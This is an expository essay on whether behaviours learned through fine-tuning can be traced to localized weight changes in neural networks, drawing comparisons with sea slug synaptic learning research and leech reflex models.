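# Explaining what a neural network has learned by locating the parameter changes behind it

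## What would it mean to explain a learned behaviour by local changes?

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A training procedure sets these numbers from examples, through many small corrections. When further training gives a network a new behaviour, some of its parameters must have changed, and one way to explain the behaviour is to identify the changes that produced it. Neuroscientists have explained simple reflexes in sea slugs this way, tracing what the animal learned to identified synapses, the junctions between its nerve cells. A language model has billions of weights, and the question of what would count as such an explanation must be made more precise before anyone can answer it.

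In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) took Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available language model with about seven billion parameters, and trained it further on 3,000 instructions paired with German answers. After this training, the model answered English instructions in German instead of English. Subtracting the old parameters from the new ones gives a list of billions of differences. To explain the new behaviour by local changes, we would have to identify which of those differences make the model answer in German.

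### Networks, fine-tuning and the weight difference

The smallest working part of a network is the unit, or artificial neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function to give one output value. Units that work side by side form a layer, and a deep network stacks many layers. The values that the units produce for a particular input are called activations, and they change from one input to the next while the weights stay the same.

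Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, the residual stream. Each layer has two parts, and both read from the stream and add their results to it. The attention part carries information from one token to another. The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each token separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, write the two steps of a layer as

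h′ = h + Attn(h)  and then  h_next = h′ + MLP(h′),

where h is the residual stream on entering the layer. The MLP itself computes W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. Here W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, b₁ and b₂ are constants that training also sets, and σ is the nonlinear function. Each row of W₁ holds the incoming weights of one unit, and each column of W₂ holds the weights through which that unit writes to the stream. Attention has matrices of its own. The query and key matrices settle which earlier tokens a token draws on; the value and output matrices settle what it takes from them and adds to the stream.

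Training works by gradient descent. A loss function L measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, and its gradient gives, for every parameter, the direction and steepness in which the loss rises. Each step moves all the trainable parameters θ a little the other way: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), with η the learning rate. Fine-tuning continues this procedure on a smaller, more specialised set of examples, starting from a network that somebody has already trained. If θ₀ stands for the parameters before fine-tuning and θ_ft for those after it, the weight difference is

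Δθ = θ_ft − θ₀.

To explain the German answers by local changes is to find some small part of Δθ that accounts for them.

Loos and Eberle mostly used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains fewer numbers. It freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a correction BA to add to it, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. The rank is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, a correction of rank 32 has 32 × (4,000 + 4,000) = 256,000 trained numbers, compared with 16 million entries in the matrix. Adding BA still generally changes all 16 million entries.

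### Four senses of "local"

That last fact shows that "local" is ambiguous. Researchers use the word for changes to a few weights, units or layers, or along a few directions, and a change can be local in one sense but not in another.

The simplest measure of how local a change is seems to be the number of weights that changed. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning, a kind of fine-tuning that rewards good outputs. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights had stayed the same, meaning that they differed by no more than 0.00001. The choice of tolerance matters. When the team retrained two of the models and let only the previously changed weights move, 94.0% and 90.5% of the weights matched those of the full run at that tolerance, and all of them matched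 at a tolerance ten times looser. A small share of the weights can also be a large number, since five per cent of seven billion is 350 million.

A change can be local in the sense that it alters only the weights into or out of a few units. This sense is closest to the sea-slug work, but it assumes that each unit has a function we can name. Barez and colleagues describe how single units often respond to several unrelated concepts, so a change at one unit may affect how the network handles all of them.

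A local change can also be one confined to a block of consecutive layers. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA in either all 32 layers or a window of eight early, middle or late layers. When the task was to learn an invented word for a familiar concept, training only the early layers worked almost as well as training all 32 (97.2% against 99.7%). The resulting model also more reliably avoided the word where it did not belong (68.0% of test cases against 39.7%), but scored 44 percentage points lower on using it in new contexts. Of the three windows, the late layers worked best for learning new facts. Such experiments show which layers can learn something when training is restricted to them, but not where unrestricted training would make the changes.

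The least intuitive sense of "local" concerns directions. A direction in the residual stream is a fixed pattern of values across all its coordinates, and a concept may correspond to such a pattern without matching any single coordinate. The simplest change to a weight matrix is a rank-one change, ΔW = uvᵀ. Given an input x, it adds u multiplied by (v·x), so the output gains the pattern u in proportion to how much of the pattern v is in the input. This change can alter every entry in the matrix, even though it does only one simple thing. Loos and Eberle trained LoRA corrections for the German behaviour at ranks from 1 to 512. Even at rank 1, giving the original model what the retrained model had computed while processing the prompt was enough to make it answer in German 68–70% of the time.

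| Change | Weights | Units | Layers | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New incoming weights for one MLP unit | one row of one matrix | one | one | one |
| Rank-one change to one MLP matrix | up to every entry of the matrix | up to all in the layer | one | one |
| Rank-32 LoRA throughout the network | nearly all in the adapted matrices | nearly all | all | 32 per matrix |
| Reinforcement learning, in the models of Mukherjee and colleagues | 4–31.5% | thousands per layer | all | nearly all |

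The bottom two rows describe nearly opposite kinds of change. Reinforcement learning changed few weights, but those weights were spread across almost every matrix, and the change to each matrix had, on average, more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. LoRA changes nearly all the weights, but only along a handful of directions. Calling either change "local" is not very informative without specifying in what respect.

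### Five claims about a located change

Suppose someone now points to a part of Δθ, local in whichever sense, and says that it is behind the German answers. That could mean any of five things, listed here roughly from weak to strong:

1. Something changed here.
2. The change is necessary: undo it, and the behaviour disappears or weakens.
3. The change is sufficient: keep it, undo all the others, and the behaviour remains.
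4. The change is specific: it matters for this behaviour and hardly at all for others.
5. The change explains the behaviour.

Evidence for one of these does not establish the next. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, give a reason to distrust the inference from "it changed a lot" to "it matters a lot". They fine-tuned four language models on sentiment classification, translation and question answering, and measured how far the attention patterns in each layer had shifted. They also estimated which components the finished model relied on, by working out how much its output would suffer if a connection carried activations from an input with the key words masked. The layers that had shifted most were largely not the ones that held the important components. They measured shifts in activations,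 so the result does not directly rank the entries of Δθ, but it is evidence against using the size of a change to judge its importance.

A change can also be largely sufficient for a learned behaviour without being necessary for it. In *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, Liao, Bao and Cao (2026) fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to recognise 13 patterns in synthetic financial charts, which raised its accuracy from 13.6% to 98.5%. When they restored the attention value and output matrices to their original weights, accuracy stayed at 98.5%. Yet when they kept the changes to those matrices and undid all the others, the model still scored 82.2%, which is 81% of the gain. The MLP changes alone recovered 99% of it. Either group of changes could produce most of the gain by itself, so undoing the attention changes did not lower accuracy. It did reduce the average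 lead of the correct answer over its closest rival, from 7.6 to 6.1.

A sufficiency figure needs a comparison as well. Liao and colleagues also kept random selections of changed weights, equal in number within each layer to the value and output weights. The random selections recovered 55.5% of the improvement in loss, against 74.5% for the value and output weights. Because an arbitrary choice recovered more than half of the improvement, the results are as much evidence of how widely the learning had spread as of the importance of the value and output weights.

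Specificity can be tested against other behaviours and against other training. Barez and colleagues define it by comparing an intervention's effect on the target behaviour with its effects on a set of control behaviours. If restoring some weights stops the model answering in German but also ruins its arithmetic, those weights are not specific to German. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, ask for placebo controls, which separate the effect of a particular intervention from the drift that any training produces. For the German model, a natural placebo would be a second training run on the same 3,000 instructions with English answers. If a weight moves just as far in that run, the size of its change does not show that it is specific to German.

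Even a change that passes all these tests may leave the behaviour unexplained. Barez and colleagues call localization a useful starting point that does not by itself reveal how a network computes or represents the information in question. In the German case, the original model could already write German when the prompt asked for it. Loos and Eberle suggest that this sort of fine-tuning may act as a learned push towards something the model can already do. If they are right, the changed weights explain why the model answers in German *rather than English*, while the grammar and vocabulary come from weights that already encoded them. A full explanation would have to describe what the changed weights respond to, what they write to the residual stream, and how the rest of the network turns that into German prose, none of which a list of entries in Δθ provides, however short the list is.

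### Why the question needs a "before"

Much research on the insides of networks examines a single finished model to find which parts produce a behaviour. Finding which changes during training brought the behaviour about is a different task, because the finished network may contain parts it cannot do without that fine-tuning left unchanged. The model's knowledge of German grammar may well be an example.

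Ciaperoni and colleagues illustrate the gap with an invented medical chatbot. The original version tells users in an emergency to call for help 85% of the time. Fine-tuning on medical facts changes the weights but raises this only to 90%. A new prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning then lowers it to 20%. An analyst who examines only the last version might find that words such as "mild" and "wait" strongly influence its answers, but could not tell whether they also did so in earlier versions. Looking for changed parameters would not explain the drop either, because the prompt altered no weights.

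Having both versions is necessary, but comparing their activations may still not identify the changed weights. Loos and Eberle took the stored record of the prompt that the German-speaking version had computed and copied it into the original model, which then answered in German in 78–97% of cases, depending on the learning rate used in training. Much of the effect came from a few tokens, such as the fixed text that frames every conversation. This locates the behaviour at certain positions in the text but does not pick out entries of Δθ, because the same weights process every position. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) add in *Dynamic Weight Grafting* that replacing an activation also erases everything earlier computation had put into it, so one cannot tell whether a component retrieves new information or merely passes it along. They swapped weights instead, fine-tuning four models on invented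 film casts and then running each with old weights at some tokens and new weights at others. Using the new weights only at the first actor's name and the last token before the answer restored nearly all of the new knowledge, while using them everywhere else restored almost none.

The answer also depends on which earlier version of the model is used for comparison. Many models go through supervised fine-tuning, in which they imitate example answers, and then through reinforcement learning. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the supervised stage left only 6–15% of weights unchanged. The finished model therefore differs in almost all its weights from the model at the end of its original training, but in only a minority of them from the model at the start of reinforcement learning.

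## How was a simple reflex's learning traced to particular synapses?

The sea slug *Aplysia californica* breathes through a gill on its back and expels seawater through a fleshy spout called the siphon. When something touches the siphon, the animal pulls in both organs. Experience changes how strongly it does this. Starting in the 1960s, the neuroscientist Eric Kandel and colleagues used this reflex to look for the physical changes behind learning.

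The reflex shows several simple kinds of learning. In habituation, the withdrawal weakens as a harmless touch is repeated. In sensitization, an electric shock to the tail strengthens the withdrawal from later touches. A shock also revives a habituated reflex, an effect called dishabituation. In classical conditioning, the shock follows each touch by half a second, and the touch comes to evoke a larger withdrawal than in animals that received the same touches and shocks minutes apart. Those unpaired animals serve as a control, like the placebo training that Ciaperoni and colleagues recommend for networks, because they show what touches and shocks do without the pairing.

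### From the skin to the muscle

A touch on the siphon excites sensory neurons whose cell bodies lie in the abdominal ganglion, a cluster of about 1,000 nerve cells. The best studied of these sensory neurons are called LE neurons. An excited sensory neuron sends a brief electrical pulse, called an action potential, along its fibre to small swellings called varicosities, where it meets other cells. The pulse lets calcium into the varicosity, which triggers the release of a chemical transmitter, glutamate, into the gap between the cells. Glutamate briefly raises the voltage of the motor neuron on the other side. This rise is called the excitatory postsynaptic potential, or EPSP. Its size after a single sensory pulse is the nearest thing in the animal to a weight in an artificial neural network. If the combined EPSPs are large enough, the motor neuron fires and a muscle contracts.

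Kupfermann, Pinsker and colleagues found in *Central and peripheral control of gill movements in aplysia* that one motor neuron, L7, connects directly with the gill muscle. The shortest route from skin to muscle therefore contains a single synapse between two central neurons. Other routes pass through interneurons, which lie between the sensory and motor neurons and may excite or inhibit the motor neurons.

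### What training alters at the synapse

Researchers traced habituation first. *Habituation in Aplysia* (Glanzman, 2009) describes two papers, published back to back in 1970, that narrowed down where the change occurs. In one, Kupfermann, Castellucci, Pinsker and Kandel kept an electrode in L7 while repeatedly touching the siphon or the surrounding mantle, and the response in L7 shrank as the reflex did. In the other, the same four researchers removed the ganglion with only a small piece of siphon skin attached. Repeatedly stimulating the skin still reduced the EPSP in L7, and no change in the motor neurons' electrical resistance could explain the decline. They then bypassed the skin by injecting current into individual sensory neurons to make them fire, and the EPSP declined in the same way. The likely site of the change was therefore the connection between the sensory neuron and L7.

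A connection can weaken on either side. Castellucci and Kandel settled the matter in 1974 with a statistical method, quantal analysis, which relies on the fact that neurons release transmitter in packets of roughly equal size. The average EPSP is then

E = m × q,

where m is the average number of packets that one pulse releases and q is the motor neuron's response to a single packet. If the sensory neuron releases less, m falls; if the motor neuron becomes less sensitive, q falls. Castellucci and Kandel found that m had fallen and q had not. Armitage and Siegelbaum supported this conclusion in 1998 with neurons grown in a dish. They blocked the motor neuron's glutamate receptors during the repeated stimulation, and the synapse weakened just the same.

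This kind of habituation wears off in less than half an hour. Ten jets of water a day for four days weakened the reflex for up to three weeks, while 40 jets on a single day left no significant effect a week later. Castellucci, Carew and Kandel found in 1978 that after the four-day training, fewer pairs of sensory and motor neurons had a detectable connection, but the connections still detectable were as strong as those in untrained animals. Bailey and Chen then used an electron microscope to examine the sensory neurons and found fewer varicosities, with fewer and smaller release sites. Lasting habituation thus looks more like deleting some of a network's connections than reducing all its weights.

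Sensitization works in the opposite direction. The tail shock excites interneurons that release serotonin onto the sensory neurons. Inside the sensory neuron, serotonin raises the level of cyclic AMP, a messenger molecule that activates the enzyme protein kinase A. The enzyme closes certain potassium channels. Since the potassium current normally helps to end an action potential, each action potential now lasts longer, so more calcium enters and the neuron releases more transmitter. *Additional component in the cellular mechanism of presynaptic facilitation* (1986) describes the longer action potential and the larger calcium signal, and argues for a further process that contributes to dishabituation. Repeated doses of serotonin also make the sensory neuron grow. In *Reinstatement of long-term memory following erasure of its behavioral and synaptic expression* (2014), Chen, Cai and colleagues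 gave five pulses of serotonin to pairs of sensory and motor neurons in a dish. Within a day, the number of varicosities rose to about 193% of its starting value, against 110% in untreated pairs.

Conditioning requires the animal to register that the touch came just before the shock. *Activity-Dependent Presynaptic Facilitation and Hebbian LTP Are Both Required and Interact* (Antonov, Antonova and colleagues, 2003) describes two ways the synapse can detect this. A sensory neuron that has just fired contains extra calcium, which primes the enzyme that makes cyclic AMP. Serotonin therefore affects this neuron more than sensory neurons that have not just fired. The motor neuron has NMDA receptors, which let calcium in only if glutamate arrives while the cell is already strongly excited, as it is when the shock makes it fire. This calcium also appears to trigger a signal back to the sensory neuron.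 As a result, only connections from sensory neurons that fired during the touch gain the extra strength from pairing.

### Recording the synapse and the behaviour together

For a long time, researchers measured the learning in whole animals and the synapses in isolated ganglia or in dishes, then pointed to the resemblance between the two. Lukowiak and Colebrook (1988), in *Classical Conditioning Alters the Efficacy of Identified Gill Motor Neurones*, objected that this evidence was only a correlation, and that it was drawn between different preparations.

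Two pieces of evidence supported the objection. In the cellular version of conditioning, experimenters made a sensory neuron fire 5 to 12 times to simulate a touch, but a real tap on the siphon produces only about three pulses. Glanzman also reports a more serious problem, involving habituation. Montarolo, Kandel and Schacher stimulated neurons in a dish in the pattern expected of sensory neurons during long-term habituation training. The synapse weakened but was back to normal the next day, whereas in trained animals the weakening had lasted. Repeated use of the synapse is therefore not enough to produce the lasting change, and something else in the animal has to contribute.

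Antonov, Kandel and Hawkins (1999), in *The Contribution of Facilitation of Monosynaptic PSPs to Dishabituation and Sensitization*, recorded a synapse and the reflex at the same time, using a siphon, tail and central nervous system pinned out in a chamber of seawater. A machine tapped one half of the partly split siphon, and a silk thread connected the other half to an instrument that measured how far it withdrew. Electrodes recorded from an LE sensory neuron and an LFS neuron, a motor neuron that moves the siphon. During dishabituation and sensitization, the EPSP between the two cells, the firing of the motor neuron and the siphon's withdrawal all changed roughly in parallel.

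They also estimated that the direct synapses contribute about one third of the reflex in this preparation. The rest comes from motor neurons outside the central ganglia, other unidentified sensory neurons, and routes through interneurons. If these contributions simply add, doubling the strength of every direct LE–LFS synapse would enlarge the withdrawal by only a third. Any larger increase would also require changes elsewhere, and the 1999 paper concluded that several mechanisms were involved.

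The later conditioning experiments support the same conclusion. Across preparations, growth in the EPSP correlated with growth in withdrawal at r = 0.355, statistically accounting for about 13% of the variation. Growth in the motor neuron's firing correlated with growth in withdrawal at r = 0.694, accounting for about 48%. Some of this gap is expected, because each experiment measured only one of many synapses, while a motor neuron's firing reflects all its inputs combined.

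The one-third figure applies only to one movement, a flaring of the siphon, in response to a fairly firm tap. For the gill and a light touch, Hickie, Cohen and Balaban (1997), in *The synapse between LE sensory neurons and gill motoneurons*, put the LE neurons' share of the motor neuron's response at about 5%, and doubted that the synapse was a valid model of gill withdrawal. A light touch activated a median of only five LE cells, which fired once or twice each. Frost, Kaplan and colleagues (1997), in *A simplified preparation for relating cellular events to behavior*, used the stimulus from earlier behavioural experiments and found a substantial LE contribution, but they too saw signs of other sensory neurons that respond sooner and to weaker stimuli. They tested those cells indirectly by moving water over the siphon, which does not make LE neurons fire, and the responses changed in training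 much as the LE synapses do. So the LE synapse seems to be fairly representative of a larger set of synapses that change in training.

### Four tests for a synaptic memory

Martin and colleagues proposed four lines of evidence for showing that a change at synapses is the memory. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019) restate them in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* and apply them to memory research as a whole. Learning should produce a detectable change in synaptic strength (detectability). Making the same change in an untrained animal should create the memory (mimicry). Preventing the change should prevent the learning, and undoing it afterwards should erase the memory.

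The evidence for detectability in *Aplysia* is very strong. Researchers have found changes at identified synapses after habituation, sensitization and conditioning, measured some of these changes during learning, and observed matching changes in anatomy.

The 2003 conditioning study also provides strong evidence from blocking the change beforehand. The measured response depends on roughly five to eight LE sensory neurons and two or three LFS motor neurons, few enough to inject most of them. Antonov and colleagues injected three to six of the sensory neurons with a substance that blocks protein kinase A. In other preparations, they injected two or three of the motor neurons with a substance that binds calcium. Either treatment abolished the conditioning, while injecting the carrier fluid alone did not. Each group had only six to ten preparations.

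The same team also injected single neurons. Pairing then no longer increased the injected cell's EPSP, but the animal learned the siphon response as well as ever. Other neurons of the same type were producing the learned response in parallel, much as either of two groups of weights could hold most of what Liao and colleagues had taught their chart-reading model. From this experiment alone, the team might have wrongly concluded that the synaptic change was irrelevant to the behaviour.

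These injections give stronger evidence about which cells changed than about which synapses did. A drug inside a sensory neuron can affect all the synapses the cell makes, including those onto interneurons and onto motor neurons outside the ganglia. Removing calcium inside a motor neuron can affect every synapse the cell receives. These broad effects may explain why blocking changes in so few cells abolished all of the conditioning, although the direct synapses between them carry only a third of the reflex.

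The evidence is weakest for mimicry. Serotonin strengthens the synapse between two neurons in a dish, but two isolated neurons can't show whether an animal's siphon-withdrawal reflex would change. To meet the criterion, an experiment would have to strengthen only these synapses in an untrained animal and find that it responds to a touch as if it had learned. The *Aplysia* work described here includes no such experiment. Abraham and colleagues found very little evidence of this kind anywhere in neuroscience. The closest case they cite concerns conditioned fear. Experimenters weakened and then restored the strength of inputs to the amygdala, a brain region important for fear, and the fear disappeared and returned accordingly. But this restored an old memory rather than creating a new one. In an artificial neural network, by contrast, copying selected weight changes into an untrained model takes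 a few lines of code.

The most disputed results come from attempts to erase the change after learning, and knowing how far the learning extends beyond the LE synapses helps in judging them.

### How many places change?

Zecevic, Wu and colleagues (1989), in *Hundreds of neurons in the Aplysia abdominal ganglion are active*, stained the ganglion with a dye whose optical signal changes with voltage, to record from many cells at once. A light touch to the siphon activated up to 150 neurons, and probably more, since the method misses some cells. Habituation and sensitization greatly changed the number of active neurons. Later dye recordings from several ganglia raised the estimate to nearly a thousand: 220 neurons in the abdominal ganglion, 110 in the pleural ganglia and 650 in the pedal ganglia. Falk, Wu and colleagues (1993), in *Nonuniform expression of habituation in the activity of distinct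 classes of neurons*, found that habituation does not show up equally in all of these neurons.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with a small circuit that exists only for this reflex. But they do not show that the reflex needs hundreds of neurons, because a neuron can respond to a touch without helping to move the gill. In a companion to the 1997 paper by Frost and colleagues, Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues found that one motor neuron, LDG1, mediates about 84% of gill withdrawal in their preparation. Changes in its firing could account for most of the change in behaviour. They also found several sites of change upstream, but not a highly distributed network.

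Some learning happens beyond the sensory-motor synapse. Lukowiak and Colebrook made a gill motor neuron fire a fixed number of times, before and after conditioning, and measured how far the gill moved. They trained without shock, tapping the siphon half a second before a stronger series of taps on the gill. The same number of firings moved the gill further after ten such pairings, but about 40% less after ten unpaired presentations. Firing the motor neuron directly bypassed the sensory synapse, so something between the motor neuron and the muscle had changed. Lukowiak and Colebrook also cite their earlier experiments, in which the sensory-motor synapse stopped strengthening after 10 to 15 trials while the reflex kept growing, and conclude that the synaptic change is neither necessary nor sufficient. The injections of 2003 are good evidence that it is necessary, at least for the siphon, but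 the claim that it is not sufficient has held up better.

The site of change also depends on where and how the experimenter touches the animal. A touch to the tail also makes the siphon withdraw, and this response habituates too. Stopfer and Carew (1996), in *Heterosynaptic Facilitation of Tail Sensory Neuron Synaptic Transmission during Habituation*, found that the tail sensory neurons' synapses become stronger during this habituation, the reverse of what the siphon work would suggest. *Network processes involved in the mediation of short-term habituation in Aplysia* (2014) attributes this form of habituation to interneurons, and adds that the mix of mechanisms varies with the strength and timing of the stimulus. Similar declines in a response can thus come from different changes, so a mechanism found for one cannot be assumed for another.

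Leonard and Edstrom (2004) went furthest in *Parallel processing in an identified neural circuit*, rejecting the idea that direct connections between LE neurons and six gill motor neurons explain gill withdrawal. They argued that the abdominal ganglion is not necessary because the body's diffuse nerve net can produce the movements by itself, whereas Kupfermann and colleagues had found the central pathways both necessary and sufficient. Leonard and Edstrom compared the circuit to a perceptron, an early kind of artificial neural network, with control and learning spread over many parallel paths. Their case against the simple gill circuit is serious, but they also wrote that no causal connection was known between change at the identified synapses and learning. That is too strong a conclusion about the wider research, given the siphon injections of the previous year.

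### A memory that came back

Chen and colleagues tested whether erasing the synaptic change erases the memory. A reminder can make an established memory temporarily fragile. A day after the five pulses of serotonin had roughly doubled the number of varicosities, they therefore gave some of the cell pairs one more pulse as a reminder, followed by anisomycin, a drug that stops cells from making proteins. By the next day, the number of varicosities in these pairs had fallen to 124% of the original, not significantly different from the 109% in pairs that had never had serotonin. Trained pairs without the combined treatment stayed near 198%. Another drug, which inhibits an enzyme thought to maintain long-term memory, also reversed the growth.

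The team then followed individual varicosities and found that the treatment removed old ones as well as new ones. Treated cells lost 68% of the varicosities that had appeared after training and 56% of the original ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The count returned to its old value, but the set of varicosities was different. Even in trained cells without the treatment, nearly half of the new varicosities and a third of the originals disappeared within a day, and further growth made up for the loss. The total amount of contact between the two neurons lasted even as individual contacts were lost and replaced. If this also holds in the animal, the change is local to a pair of cells but not to any particular contact between them.

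More surprisingly, when the same treatments removed the behavioural signs of long-term sensitization in whole animals, the experimenters could afterwards reinstate the memory, so some trace of the training must have survived. Chen and colleagues argued that this trace was probably in the neurons' nuclei, as lasting chemical marks that regulate which genes are active. They reported that forming the memory required such changes.

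Trettenbrein (2016), in *The Demise of the Synapse As the Locus of Memory*, took this as evidence for the more general thesis that the brain stores information in molecules inside its cells and that synapses are ill suited to the task. However, Trettenbrein describes the memory as surviving in cultured neurons that had lost their synapses, which combines results from two separate preparations. The counts of varicosities came from cultures, while the memory returned in intact animals, whose varicosities nobody counted.

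That gap leaves room for other explanations. The direct synapses carry only part of the reflex, so the surviving trace could have been in the interneurons, in the unidentified sensory neurons or at the muscle. It could also have been a difference in the pattern of connections that a total count does not reveal. Langille and Brown (2018), in *The Synaptic Theory of Memory*, defend the synaptic view along similar lines. They answer Trettenbrein that neurophysiologists do not regard the synapse as the sole site of memory. They argue that a memory is held in a network of many modified synapses and in changes inside the cells, so it can weaken without vanishing when some of the synapses are lost. This reply is reasonable, but the more places a memory may occupy, the harder it becomes for any experiment on particular synapses to count against the theory.

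Glanzman, who took part in the 2014 experiments, later wrote a more cautious assessment with Abraham and Jones. They found still no conclusive proof that memories reside at synapses, but also little evidence that any other mechanism is sufficient by itself for long-term storage, especially in mammals. The *Aplysia* results are consistent with a distinction between storing a memory and expressing it. The learned behaviour disappears when the extra synaptic strength does, so the synapses matter for what the animal does, but they may or may not also hold the information from which the behaviour can return. The question is different for an artificial network, where only the parameters persist after training. If a behaviour returns easily after someone has undone part of Δθ, the remaining weights, including those of the original model, must make that possible.

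### What made the local explanation workable

Despite these qualifications, the work on *Aplysia* connected learning to identified cells more closely than most of neuroscience has managed, largely because only two or three motor neurons drive the measured movement. An experimenter can therefore intervene on all of them at once. Doing so abolished the conditioning, whereas intervening on only some of them had no effect.

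The cells are also large and recognisable. L7 in one slug corresponds to L7 in the next, so laboratories could build on one another's recordings for decades. Bailey and Chen's anatomical comparisons also depended on this correspondence. Nobody can examine a neuron under an electron microscope and then train the animal it came from, so they had to compare neurons in trained slugs with neurons of the same kind in untrained ones.

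Because the path to the muscle is short, an increase in the transmitter reaching a motor neuron that drives the muscle largely explains why the siphon moves further. Researchers could also stimulate each stage of the path separately, which is how Lukowiak and Colebrook could find a change beyond the synapse.

Finally, researchers had one response to measure, in millimetres, though measuring it took some care. *Relationship between dishabituation, sensitization, and inhibition*, by Hawkins, Cohen and colleagues, examined how the results depend on which aspect of the reflex is measured, how soon after the shock, and where on the body the shock lands. After a tail shock, the responses of the gill and the siphon can briefly change in opposite directions, and so can different movements of the siphon. Antonov and colleagues therefore insisted on matching each component of the behaviour with the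 neurons that produce it, and the behaviour they explained best was the withdrawal of one half of a siphon.

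## Why might a network's learning have no single site?

When something presses on the skin of a medicinal leech, the muscles under the spot contract and those on the opposite side relax, so the body bends away in a U shape. The wiring of this reflex gives much less reason than that of the sea slug's withdrawal reflex to expect that learning would change only a few synapses, even though the two reflexes look equally simple.

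Lockery, Fang and Sejnowski, in *Neural Network Analysis of Distributed Representations of Dynamical Sensory-Motor Transformations*, describe a three-layer circuit in the leech. Four pressure-sensitive neurons, each serving one quarter of the body wall, excite a layer of interneurons, which drive eight types of motor neuron. Physiologists had identified nine types of interneuron that help the leech bend away from a touch on its back. Most receive substantial input from three or four of the sensory neurons, so they are also active when the touch comes from the side or from below. Some of their effects on the muscles are then wrong for the movement.

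Lockery and colleagues used a model with 10 interneurons to test whether a population of such unselective cells could produce every bend, or whether the leech must also have interneurons dedicated to each direction. They trained the model with a form of gradient descent to reproduce the voltages recorded in the motor neurons. After 6,000 to 10,000 rounds of training, it matched the recordings closely without any dedicated cells. Most of its interneurons were active in every kind of bend, and their many helpful and unhelpful contributions added up to the right movement.

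Lockery and Sejnowski (1993), in *A lower bound on the detectability of nonassociative learning*, modeled how learning might change a reflex circuit. Their network had 4 sensory neurons, 10 to 40 interneurons, 8 motor neurons and up to 480 connections. They first adjusted the connections until the model reproduced the size and timing of the motor neurons' responses before any conditioning. Then they optimized the same network again to produce the responses of a habituated or sensitized reflex. Subtracting the first set of connections from the second gives the model's Δθ. The changes were small and scattered over the whole network, and each contributed only a little to the learning. To account for even half of the learning, an experimenter would have to detect differences of a few tenths of a millivolt, or 3–5% of an average synaptic potential.

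The model does not show that leeches learn this way, because an optimization algorithm chose the changes and an animal may follow a different rule. In *Aplysia*, for example, serotonin strengthens the synapses of particular sensory neurons. The result applies more directly to artificial networks, because people train them with algorithms of this kind. Anyone with a network's files can read every weight exactly, but it may be that no single change accounts for much of the behaviour.

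### How gradient descent spreads a change

Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. Take the weight w_ij, through which unit i feeds unit j. A small change in this weight alters the input to unit j in proportion to a_i, the activation of unit i. The loss then changes at a rate δ_j, which depends on everything downstream of unit j. One training step is therefore

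Δw_ij = −η a_i δ_j,

where η is the learning rate. The weight stays where it is only if unit i is silent or unit j makes no difference to the error. Few weights in a densely connected network meet either condition for every training example, so nearly all of them move, though often hardly at all, as in the reinforcement-learning runs that Mukherjee and colleagues examined.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce English text. The network distinguished consonants from vowels by two characteristic patterns of activity across all its hidden units (the units between input and output), rather than developing a separate unit for each.

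Gradient descent also tends to make many small changes rather than a few large ones. Suppose a linear unit multiplies each of n inputs of equal size x by a weight and adds up the results, and its output has to rise by d. A single weight could achieve this by growing by d/x. If all n weights grow equally, each has to grow by only d/(nx), and the sum of the squared changes is n times smaller. For a linear unit trained on squared error in small steps, gradient descent reaches the solution with the smallest such sum.

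### Four weights and two answers

A linear unit with four weights is enough to show what this does to the idea of a site. Let it learn answers to two inputs,

k₁ = ½(1, 1, 1, 1) and k₂ = ½(1, −1, 1, −1).

The inputs k₁ = (½, ½, ½, ½) and k₂ = (½, −½, ½, −½) both have length 1. They are also orthogonal, meaning that multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products gives 0. Suppose a linear unit starts with weights (2, 2, 2, 2), so that it outputs 4 for k₁ and 0 for k₂. We then train it to output 2 for k₂. Each step adds a multiple of k₂ to the weights, and the steps add up to 2k₂ = (1, −1, 1, −1). Every weight has moved up or down by 1, and the output for k₁ is still 4.

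| | Weights | Answer to k₁ | Answer to k₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | (2, 2, 2, 2) | 4 | 0 |
| After learning | (3, 1, 3, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| First weight reverted | (2, 1, 3, 1) | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Only the first change kept | (3, 2, 2, 2) | 4.5 | 0.5 |

Reverting the first weight removes only a quarter of the new answer. It also shifts the old answer by −0.5, although training had left that answer unchanged. Keeping only the first change produces a quarter of the new answer and also changes the old one. With a million weights and a similar pair of inputs, each change would account for a millionth of the new answer.

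The final weights are 4k₁ + 2k₂. The unit stores both answers in the same four numbers by adding their patterns together, which is called superposed storage. No weight belongs to only one answer. The unit still retrieves each answer without error, because the k₂ part contributes nothing when the input is k₁, and vice versa.

In another sense, this change is completely local, because it lies entirely along one direction. If we described the weights by how much they contain of k₁, k₂ and two further orthogonal patterns, instead of listing them one by one, training would have changed only one number, from 0 to 2.

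The point carries over to a whole layer. Add a second unit that reads the same inputs and has to learn to answer −4 to k₂. Its weights change by (−2, 2, −2, 2), and the changes to the two units together form the matrix

ΔW = uvᵀ, with u = (2, −4) and v = k₂.

This rank-one change alters all eight entries. We know its input direction here because we chose the input, but in a large network, researchers need special methods to search for it.

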